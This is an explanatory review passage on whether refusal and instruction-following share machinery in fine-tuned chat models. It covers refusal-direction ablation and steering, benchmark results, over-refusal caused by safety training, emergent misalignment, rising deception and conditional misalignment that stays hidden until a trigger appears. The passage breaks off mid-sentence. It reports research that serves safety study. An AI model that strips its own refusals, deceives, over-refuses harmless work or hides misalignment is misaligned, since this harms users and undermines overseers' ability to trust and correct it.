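# Are refusal and instruction-following entangled inside fine-tuned language models?

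## What are refusal and instruction-following, and what would make them entangled?

Refusal and instruction-following are behaviours that developers train into chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A refusal is a response that declines a request, usually a harmful one. Instruction-following means doing what a prompt asks, including meeting its constraints on format, length and content. It differs from knowledge and reasoning skill because a model can get the history of the Roman Republic right and still ignore a request to tell it in fifty words. The two behaviours are entangled if changing one changes the other.

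Whether refusal and instruction-following are entangled matters to people who modify models. Companies train released chat models further on their own data and want them to keep refusing harmful requests. Other users of open models try to remove the refusals without affecting anything else. Both groups rely on being able to change one behaviour without changing the other.

A model that refuses to write a phishing email has not done what the prompt asked, so on harmful requests refusal and compliance exclude each other by definition. The open question is whether a model that has lost its refusals still keeps to a word limit on a harmless prompt, and whether a model with extra training on word limits still refuses harmful requests. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrow definition that suits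 this question: an instruction is a constraint on one aspect of the output, such as a maximum number of sentences, that a user can attach to many different requests.

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) covers refusals of incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that treat the model as a person. It also covers over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request.

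### How one training process produces both

A language model starts out as a base model, trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). When given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in text. Developers turn the base model into a chat model through further training, called post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides one full post-training recipe, with its data and intermediate models.

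Their first training stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The training data contained 939,344 prompts. About 111,000 concerned safety and other requests that a model should decline or handle with care, and about 30,000 included precise constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs. The rest covered mathematics, code, general chat and other skills. Training works the same way for all of these, with each update making the example response to a prompt more likely.

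Preference training follows. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example pairs a preferred response y⁺ with a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt x, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. The formula is the same whatever the preference is about. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a single DPO stage that includes both pairs that teach length limits and pairs in which a refusal is preferred to the model's own earlier answer.

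Tülu 3's training ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded only for answers that a check confirms are correct. Lambert and colleagues used this stage for mathematics and checkable instructions, so it directly rewarded instruction-following but did not reward refusal.

Safety training depends mostly on which examples go into the shared mix, and a poor choice can entangle refusal with instruction-following. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes adding short, harmless requests such as "Write..." and "Explain..." to a safety mix. Without them, the data would have paired short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse a request because it is short.

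Post-training has a large effect on how models respond to harmful requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 3.0% for the chat version after SFT and 3.9% for the finished chat model.

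People who adapt a finished chat model usually choose between two methods. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W, giving W + BA. LoRA needs far less memory and limits the change in each weight matrix to a few dimensions. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which full fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal more than LoRA did.

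### Directions, ablation and steering

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation, h.

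The user's words reach the model inside a chat template, a fixed frame with markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took their measurements at the template tokens that come after the instruction. By then the model has read the whole request and has not yet written a word. From these activations they computed a difference in means:

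r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

They used 128 requests of each kind and repeated the calculation at every layer and every template position after the instruction. They kept the direction that worked best at removing and inducing refusals while changing the model's other behaviour little. This selection already favours a direction with few side effects, which matters for anyone studying those effects. A chat model declines nearly every request in the harmful set and carries out nearly every request in the harmless set, so r can mix the recognition of harm, the act of refusing and the absence of compliance.

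Stolfo and colleagues used a cleaner contrast to find directions for instructions. They ran each request with and without a constraint such as "in JSON format", then averaged the difference in activations over many requests.

Researchers mostly do one of two things with a direction. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along it. With r scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h · r) r

where h · r, the dot product, is the reading of h along r. Steering adds a multiple of some vector v:

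h′ = h + αv

Arditi and colleagues ablated r at every layer and token but added their vector at only one layer. They also showed that removing r from every matrix that writes to the residual stream has the same effect as this ablation and makes it permanent in the weights.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose for illustration that one has only two, h = (3, 4), and that the refusal direction is r = (1, 0). The reading along r is 3, and ablation leaves (0, 4). If the model stores "keep to the word limit" along (0, 1), the reading along that direction stays at 4. If it instead stores the instruction along (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with r, the reading falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so ablating refusal also removes more than a third of the instruction signal.

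The loss of 1.8 is the overlap between the two directions (0.6) times the reading along r (3). On a harmless prompt, the reading along r may be much smaller. For another invented example, h = (0.5, 4), the instruction reading would fall only from 3.5 to 3.2. The overlap can therefore have little effect on the prompts where people measure instruction-following. Steering has a similar side effect. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original h raises the refusal reading from 3 to 4.2, while adding 2 × (0, 1) leaves it at 3.

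### Three senses of entanglement

The behaviours themselves may rise and fall together across models, or one may rise as the other falls. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model seems to show the second pattern. Its score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 72.8 after SFT to 81.1 after DPO and 82.4 in the final model, while its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 and then 85.5. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same two measures for a 32-billion-parameter chat model. DPO lowered its safety score by about three points and left IFEval almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning then raised both slightly.

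Refusal and instruction-following are entangled in activations when their directions overlap, as in the second half of the invented example. They are entangled in weights when both depend on the same parameters, so editing those parameters disturbs both behaviours.

None of these implies another. For example, refusal and instruction-following can change together even if they share no parts of the model. A model whose output has collapsed into gibberish neither refuses nor follows instructions, and a single fine-tuning run can change two separate sets of weights at once.

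A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it. The title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* describes such a case, in which a probe can still detect harmfulness while refusal weakens.

Directions at right angles are weaker evidence of independence than the invented example suggests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that ablating one direction can alter how strongly the model represents another at right angles to it, because later layers transform the activation in non-linear ways. They propose a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*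 (2024) gives a purely statistical version of the problem. The first and second coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 lie along perpendicular axes, but if the first is close to 1, the second must be close to 0.

Overlap in weights also does not imply overlap in directions, or vice versa. If a neuron adds (1, 1) to the residual stream, deleting it lowers the readings along both (1, 0) and (0, 1), although those directions do not overlap. Conversely, two neurons with no weights in common can write to directions that overlap heavily.

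### What the benchmarks measure

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit, valid JSON or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands, while loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after formatting marks or an opening or closing line are removed. Either score can be reported as the share of instructions met or the share of prompts in which every instruction is met. In the original tests, under strict scoring, GPT-4 met 83.6% of instructions but met all the instructions in only 76.9% of prompts. Two papers that report "IFEval" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

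IFEval is a narrow test. *LIFT* (2026) notes that each prompt has one to three constraints, none of them on content. Developers also train for it. Lambert and colleagues, for example, generated their constraint data from the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model scores 85.6 on IFEval but 32.3 on IFBench, a harder successor with 58 types of constraint. A change to a model may therefore leave its IFEval score steady while making it worse at following kinds of instructions it has trained on less.

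IFEval's program does not check whether a response answers the request, so Stolfo and colleagues added a separate judge for the quality of the answer. They also found that models met format constraints about 10% of the time when the prompt did not mention them. A model that wrongly refuses a harmless prompt will usually miss a 400-word minimum, which lowers its IFEval score even if it can still follow constraints.

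General benchmarks are a poor substitute for instruction-following tests such as IFEval. When Lambert and colleagues left out the synthetic data they had written for mathematics, code and precise instructions, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, from 62.1 to 62.4. Reporting only MMLU after editing a model therefore doesn't show whether the model still follows instructions.

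To measure refusal, researchers send a model harmful requests from public sets and record harmful compliance, the share of requests it carries out. The sets are less varied than their sizes suggest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled three of them and removed near-duplicates, which cut one, AdvBench, from 520 requests to 360. Scoring is also harder than for IFEval. A response can avoid every stock apology and still contain nothing harmful, so Arditi and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately had a judge model look for harmful content. Latif and colleagues warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

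A model that rarely complies with harmful requests isn't necessarily refusing them, either. Latif and colleagues tested a version of Olmo 3 trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 10.3%, against 39.0% for the base model. It may refuse more, or its answers may just be less useful to a criminal, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Over-refusal has to be tested separately, usually with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that overcautious models tend to decline.

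### Four possible outcomes

With both behaviours measured, any change to a model that has both ends in one of four ways.

| Refusal | Instruction-following | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The change missed both behaviours, or was too weak to matter |
| Lost | Lost | The behaviours share parts, or the change damaged the model generally |
| Lost | Kept | Refusal can go separately, or the instruction test was too easy |
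| Kept | Lost | Instruction-following can go separately, or the model now declines too much |

If a change to a model removes both refusal and instruction-following, it takes a third measurement, such as a knowledge test, to rule out general damage. Losing only refusal is weaker evidence of separate machinery than it seems, because the two behaviours might share machinery, with refusal being more fragile. Finding one change that removes only refusal and another that removes only instruction-following is much stronger evidence.

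Tülu 3 comes close to such a pair by removing training data. Without the safety data, the safety average was 74.7 instead of 93.1, while IFEval fell only from 72.8 to 71.0. Without the synthetic skill data, IFEval fell 19 points and safety rose slightly, to 93.9. Lambert and colleagues concluded that their safety data were "generally orthogonal" to the rest. This is behavioural evidence about what a model learns in training, with instruction-following measured directly. A model that can learn either behaviour without the other's data may still store both in the same weights.

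In a similar experiment in *Olmo 3*, however, adding safety data to a basic SFT mix lowered IFEval from 61.7 to 56.0. Adding mathematics data instead lowered it more, to 54.0, and adding code or science data lowered it to 57.3. It is more likely that almost any extra data without constraints dilutes the training on constraints than that refusals have a special effect.

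## Do fine-tuned models lose refusals and instruction-following together?

Removing data from Tülu 3's training mix changed how the model was originally trained, but most people who modify a model start with a finished chat model. The evidence on the effects of this further training is mostly behavioural. Researchers fine-tune a chat model, send it harmful requests and compare its answers with the original model's. They test instruction-following far less often, and sometimes only by measuring accuracy on the task they trained the model for.

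### When a broken model looks unsafe

A model that has lost the ability to answer properly can be mistaken for one that has lost its refusals. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to fine-tune each of four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and from the Llama and Qwen families, on five harmless datasets. Alpaca is a general collection of instructions and answers. The other four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). They used four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which produced 400 checkpoints. They tested these on 1,840 harmful questions and used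 Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, to label each response safe or unsafe.

The correct answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and some models fine-tuned on ARC also answered open-ended questions with a letter. Similarly, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. Such replies don't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard marked many of the one-letter ones as unsafe, probably because they were unlike its training data. Lost competence therefore probably explains much of the rise in measured harmfulness among the ARC checkpoints with the best task accuracy. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen 8B.

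A model that answers "C" to open-ended requests has lost both refusal and instruction-following. A multiple-choice knowledge test would not reveal the damage, since Qwen 4B's accuracy on one such test, ARC, rose from 78.2% to 86.9%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring the responses' perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. Qwen 4B checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates.

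Task accuracy is also a poor measure of instruction-following because a model can get much better at following the single instruction it was trained on while getting worse at all the others. Llama 1B scored 19.3% on ARC before fine-tuning, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to answer in the requested form. It scored 68.6% after fine-tuning, and some of that gain probably came from learning to follow one format.

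### Scores that depend on the judge, the epoch and the seed

The choice of judge matters even when the replies make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored their Alpaca models for harmfulness with Llama Guard and for compliance with SORRY-Bench's evaluator, which decides whether a response carries out the request. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. In Llama 1B the two scores often moved in opposite directions. Between the first epoch and the fifth, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall.

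The choice of questions can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B's harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on another set of harmful questions.

Harmfulness also depends on when training stops. On the four checkable tasks, it generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were back near their original rates, Qwen 4B was safer than before, and only Llama 1B was worse on average. Someone who stops after one epoch will therefore report more damage to safety than someone who trains until task accuracy peaks.

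Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, saw no such recovery. When they trained Llama 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, another general instruction dataset, harmful compliance either kept rising with further epochs or stayed at its raised level. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench evaluator, which scores compliance, and compliance was also the score that rose with training when Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Llama 1B.

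Across 150 checkpoints, Fraser and colleagues varied details that should not matter, such as the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. Training on Alpaca or Dolly substantially raised harmful compliance for both models, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the most extreme case, Llama 1B after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports even larger gaps between seeds, of up to 26 points. Sampling adds more noise. At a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model choose less likely words, the Llama models complied more on average than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A change of a few points in a single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence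 of a real effect.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether training itself makes the model less safe. They kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but replaced the answers with ones that Llama 1B had written itself. Training on these reduced safety far less, and one epoch of the Dolly version even made the model slightly safer. So the effect of extra training on refusals depends heavily on the content or style of the new answers.

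A compliance rate also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues found that answers to requests for hate speech became clearly more toxic in a Mistral model trained on Dolly. The corresponding Llama model complied more often than before training, but its answers were on average not much more toxic.

### Medical models and the case for "more obedient, less safe"

Training on general instructions often weakens refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, training on Alpaca weakened them in all 21 LoRA runs. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens refusals by making models more obedient. Medical versions of open chat models are a useful test of this because many exist and their developers wanted better medical performance, not fewer refusals.

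*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room. Given a description of the room, a description of 11 robot skills, and one instruction, the model had to reply with an action in JSON or refuse. One of the 270 harmful instructions told the robot to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. A judge model decided whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

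Overall, medical training did not significantly change how often models broke the principles. The average violation rate was 3.4 points lower in the medical models, and 7 of the 14 pairs improved. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, broke the principles less often than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models broke them more often. MedGemma broke them more often at 4 billion parameters and less often at 27 billion.

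Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe fit the "less safe" half of the description, but the evidence for "more obedient" is thinner. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote all 270 instructions into harmless, everyday requests for a robot, but their main measure on these was the share that a model refused outright. They give no separate score for following the instructions correctly. Without one, UltraMedical's improvement is also hard to interpret, because a model that had become worse at issuing robot commands might also break fewer rules.

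How often a model refuses before fine-tuning also matters. The 17 Llama-family models in the test had an average violation rate of 80.7%, and none was below 60%. Such a model has few refusals to lose in this setting, so a small change after medical fine-tuning is little evidence of how well the training preserves them.

### Safety training that produces too many refusals

Over-refusal, the opposite problem, is by definition a failure to follow instructions. It is a narrow one, because the tests mostly use prompts that resemble harmful requests.

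In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced much of it to the wording of the training examples. They trained each base model on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. A typical safety response opens with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then explains what is wrong with the request. They kept the requests the same and moved or deleted parts of the responses.

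After training on responses in the usual format, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It answered 60% when Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal to the end of the training responses, and 71% when they deleted the refusal and kept only the explanation. Explanations that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, raised this to 80%. Across all these formats, the model complied with between 2% and 6% of the requests in two harmful sets. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, rising from 49% with the usual format to 75% with explanations only, but its compliance with harmful requests also rose, from at most 1% to between 4% and 6%.

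Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals teach a model to react to surface features. In their example, the model trained with stock refusals declined to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon. The model trained only on explanations described the dangers of blowing up a house and gave instructions for blowing up a balloon.

Many of Llama's refusals of harmless requests were therefore unnecessary, because small changes to the training text removed them with little loss of safety. This result concerns only the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Kim and Kim did not run IFEval, so we don't know whether the models kept to word limits or formats. Their general benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Llama averaged 54.1 over six tests of knowledge and reasoning with the usual format and 53.3 with explanations only, although the model with the usual format was refusing most of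 XSTest's harmless prompts.

Across 72 finished models from different developers, Nakao and Takemoto found almost no correlation (−0.10) between the violation rate and the over-refusal rate. Within one developer's models, however, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, with correlations of −0.89 for seven Claude models and −0.82 for seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5% of the harmless robot instructions, compared with an average of 11.9% over all 72 models. Differences in the quality of developers' safety training are probably large enough to hide a trade-off that each developer still faces. Seven models per family is a small sample, though, and the versions differ in much besides caution.

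More refusals don't always make a model safer, either. Nakao and Takemoto took the 17 models with the highest violation rates and added a short reminder to the prompt asking them to be responsible. MedGemma 4B's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. But all 17 models, including MedGemma, still had violation rates of at least 71.9% on the harmful instructions.

### Misaligned models that still refuse

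In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals because the model produces harmful views or advice that nobody requested.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and included StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. They compared the insecure-code model with the original GPT-4o and with a version trained on secure code.

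| Test | Insecure code | Secure code | Original GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (StrongREJECT) | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on a deception test | 26.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 63.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |

The difference in refusals is about three requests. A company that checked only StrongREJECT would have concluded that its model was as safe as before.

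Training a model to comply has a very different effect on the same benchmark. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such training lowered StrongREJECT refusals by 62.3% in ordinary chat models and by 45.3% in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. None of these models was GPT-4o, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

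Losing refusals also does not make a model broadly malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained without refusal examples and then rewarded for answering every query. It scored 7% on the paper's misalignment test. Its bad answers were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and did not show general malice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on wrong advice about health, law or car repair, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training.

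So one kind of training produced misalignment but left refusals almost intact, and another removed refusals without producing broad misalignment. This is good behavioural evidence that refusal rates and misalignment scores measure different things. But the two aren't fully independent. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers, the helpful-only version became considerably more misaligned than the version with safety training.

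Fine-tuning on harmless data may even reduce misalignment while weakening refusals. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But benign examples in the style of Alpaca weaken refusals, so a developer who used them to repair a misaligned model could also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, although their test questions about safety and harm were similar to that training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites work that induced the effect in models with only half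 a billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to become misaligned this way.

A low score on a standard misalignment test doesn't rule out misalignment either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave the misalignment in place but hidden until some feature of the prompt triggers it.

These experiments provide little evidence about instruction-following, partly because of how researchers filter the models' answers. A model trained on code sometimes answers an ordinary question with a Python program, much as the ARC models answered with a letter. *Conditional misalignment* describes removing such answers before calculating the misalignment rate. That is sensible for testing whether a model has become malicious, but it discards clear cases of a model failing to do what the user asked.

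### Both behaviours in the same fine-tuned models

Few studies report both IFEval scores and refusal rates for the same fine-tuned checkpoints. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams measured both, but on stages of their own post-training. Studies of later fine-tuning tend to measure only one of the two. For example, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measures how harmless fine-tuning changes responses to three sets of harmful requests. It explicitly focuses on safety and does not claim that the models remain as useful as before.

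In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring refusal and instruction-following together. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. For each, they measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, the coherence of the answers, the refusal rate and a capability score that averages IFEval with ARC and GSM8K. The table lists each model's average change over the 13 datasets, in percentage points.

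| Model | Capability (including IFEval) | Coherence | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Ministral declined somewhat on every measure, which looks like general damage. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much capability but refused slightly more often than before. Qwen3 8B refused less often and scored slightly higher on capability. Qwen3.8 27B kept both its refusals and its capability, but its other behaviours hardly changed either. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their LoRA setup had little effect on this model because it adapted the attention weights in only 16 of the 64 layers. If so, the training was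 too weak to test whether refusals and capability decline together.

Across the eight models, the changes in capability and refusal have a correlation of only about 0.2, calculated from the averages in the table. If fine-tuning always damaged the two together, the correlation should be much higher. But eight models is a very small sample, and each average may combine datasets that raised refusals with others that lowered them. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed.

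The capability score also doesn't isolate instruction-following, because it averages IFEval with two other tests. Ministral's average fell by 6.7 points, which could mean a 20-point fall on IFEval and no change on the other two tests, or a 6.7-point fall on all three. Domingues and colleagues list the three scores separately in an appendix, and those are the figures to compare with refusal. The refusal rate has a similar weakness, since it appears to cover all eight kinds of test prompt, including questions that check for invented facts, rather than just harmful requests.

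The same data give a second example of a model that goes wrong without refusing less. Domingues and colleagues express each change in bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Gemma 4 31B had an average Δ of 0.425 for deception, which would take a model that started out deceptive in 50% of its answers to about 71%. Over the same fine-tunes, Gemma's refusal rate rose by 0.9 points and its capability score by 0.3.

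## Does a model represent harm, refusal and instructions separately?

Refusal and instruction-following could vary independently in tests and still depend on the same signals inside the model, so researchers also study activations, mostly in open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Much of this work tries to separate the model's representation of refusal from its representation of harm, since the refusal direction can reflect both.

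### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) found that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the request. This suggests that a refusal can form after the model has read the whole request. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins.

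Harm and refusal usually go together, so the informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases grouped by whether the request was harmful, with accepted harmful requests closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, with accepted harmful requests closer to accepted harmless ones.

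The grouping at the end of the template could also have arisen because the model misjudged these requests and refused the ones it classed as harmful. Steering can help to settle this, but refusals alone can't distinguish the harm direction from the refusal direction, because adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore uses a prompt that asks, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When Zhao and colleagues steered along the harm direction, answers about harmless requests changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

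This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction may simply make that word more likely.

Readings at the end of the request also have a weakness, which is that they can reflect the final token as well as harm. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the request explained the reading along the harm direction. For example, if harmful requests in a test set end in question marks more often than harmless ones, a difference in means will pick up the punctuation. Punctuation is unlikely to explain the readings fully, though. Even after a correction for the final token, harm readings from models with the same pretraining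 data had an average correlation of 0.74 in most of the data mixes. The steering result is also hard to explain by punctuation alone.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal strong. Their detector, built on the harm signal, caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its harm signal. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harm and refusal directions more closely. It reports better safety with no loss of general capabilities, which may not include instruction-following.

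### How harm leads to refusal

A model can represent harm and refusal separately and still refuse because it detects harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests this with harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming words. The model refused every harmful request, including those without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words, although a probe gave these requests a low average harm score of 0.23. Refusal in this model therefore depends mainly on harm, but alarming words can also trigger it.

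Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view. A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used, the calculation has two steps:

z = TopK( E(h − b) + c )

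ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder E gives each feature a score, and TopK sets all but the k highest scores to zero. The decoder D rebuilds the activation from the remaining features. The network also learns the constants b and c. Training makes the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to the original h. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features with k = 100. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise, for example in Python code. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress individual features and see what changes.

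*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studies Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers looked for the features that most influenced refusal. They treated features common to all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the others as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a much larger random set of features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

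So harm features partly drive refusal features. However, the labels are reliable only if harm features differ between categories, because a feature that represents harm in general would appear in all seven and count as a refusal feature. Some other evidence supports this assumption. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, which follows Olmo 3 7B through training, reports that the directions for different kinds of harm never merge into one.

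### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusals unrelated to harm may use a different mechanism. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concerned safety or content policy, one over-refusal, and four other reasons to decline, such as an incomplete request.

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The safety directions were generally more similar to one another than to the directions for missing information or ability.

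Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. With each of the 11, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts that it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded. For example, steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human.

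The differences were clearer under ablation. Ablating the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, were beyond the models' abilities or treated the models as people. Ablating a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly, turning 87.1% of Qwen's refusals into answers, 81.1% of Gemma's and 69.5% of Llama's.

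A simple model accounts for most of this. Suppose that every refusal direction is the sum of a shared core c and a part s that is specific to one kind of refusal, and that all these parts have length 1 and lie at right angles. The cosine between two refusal directions is then

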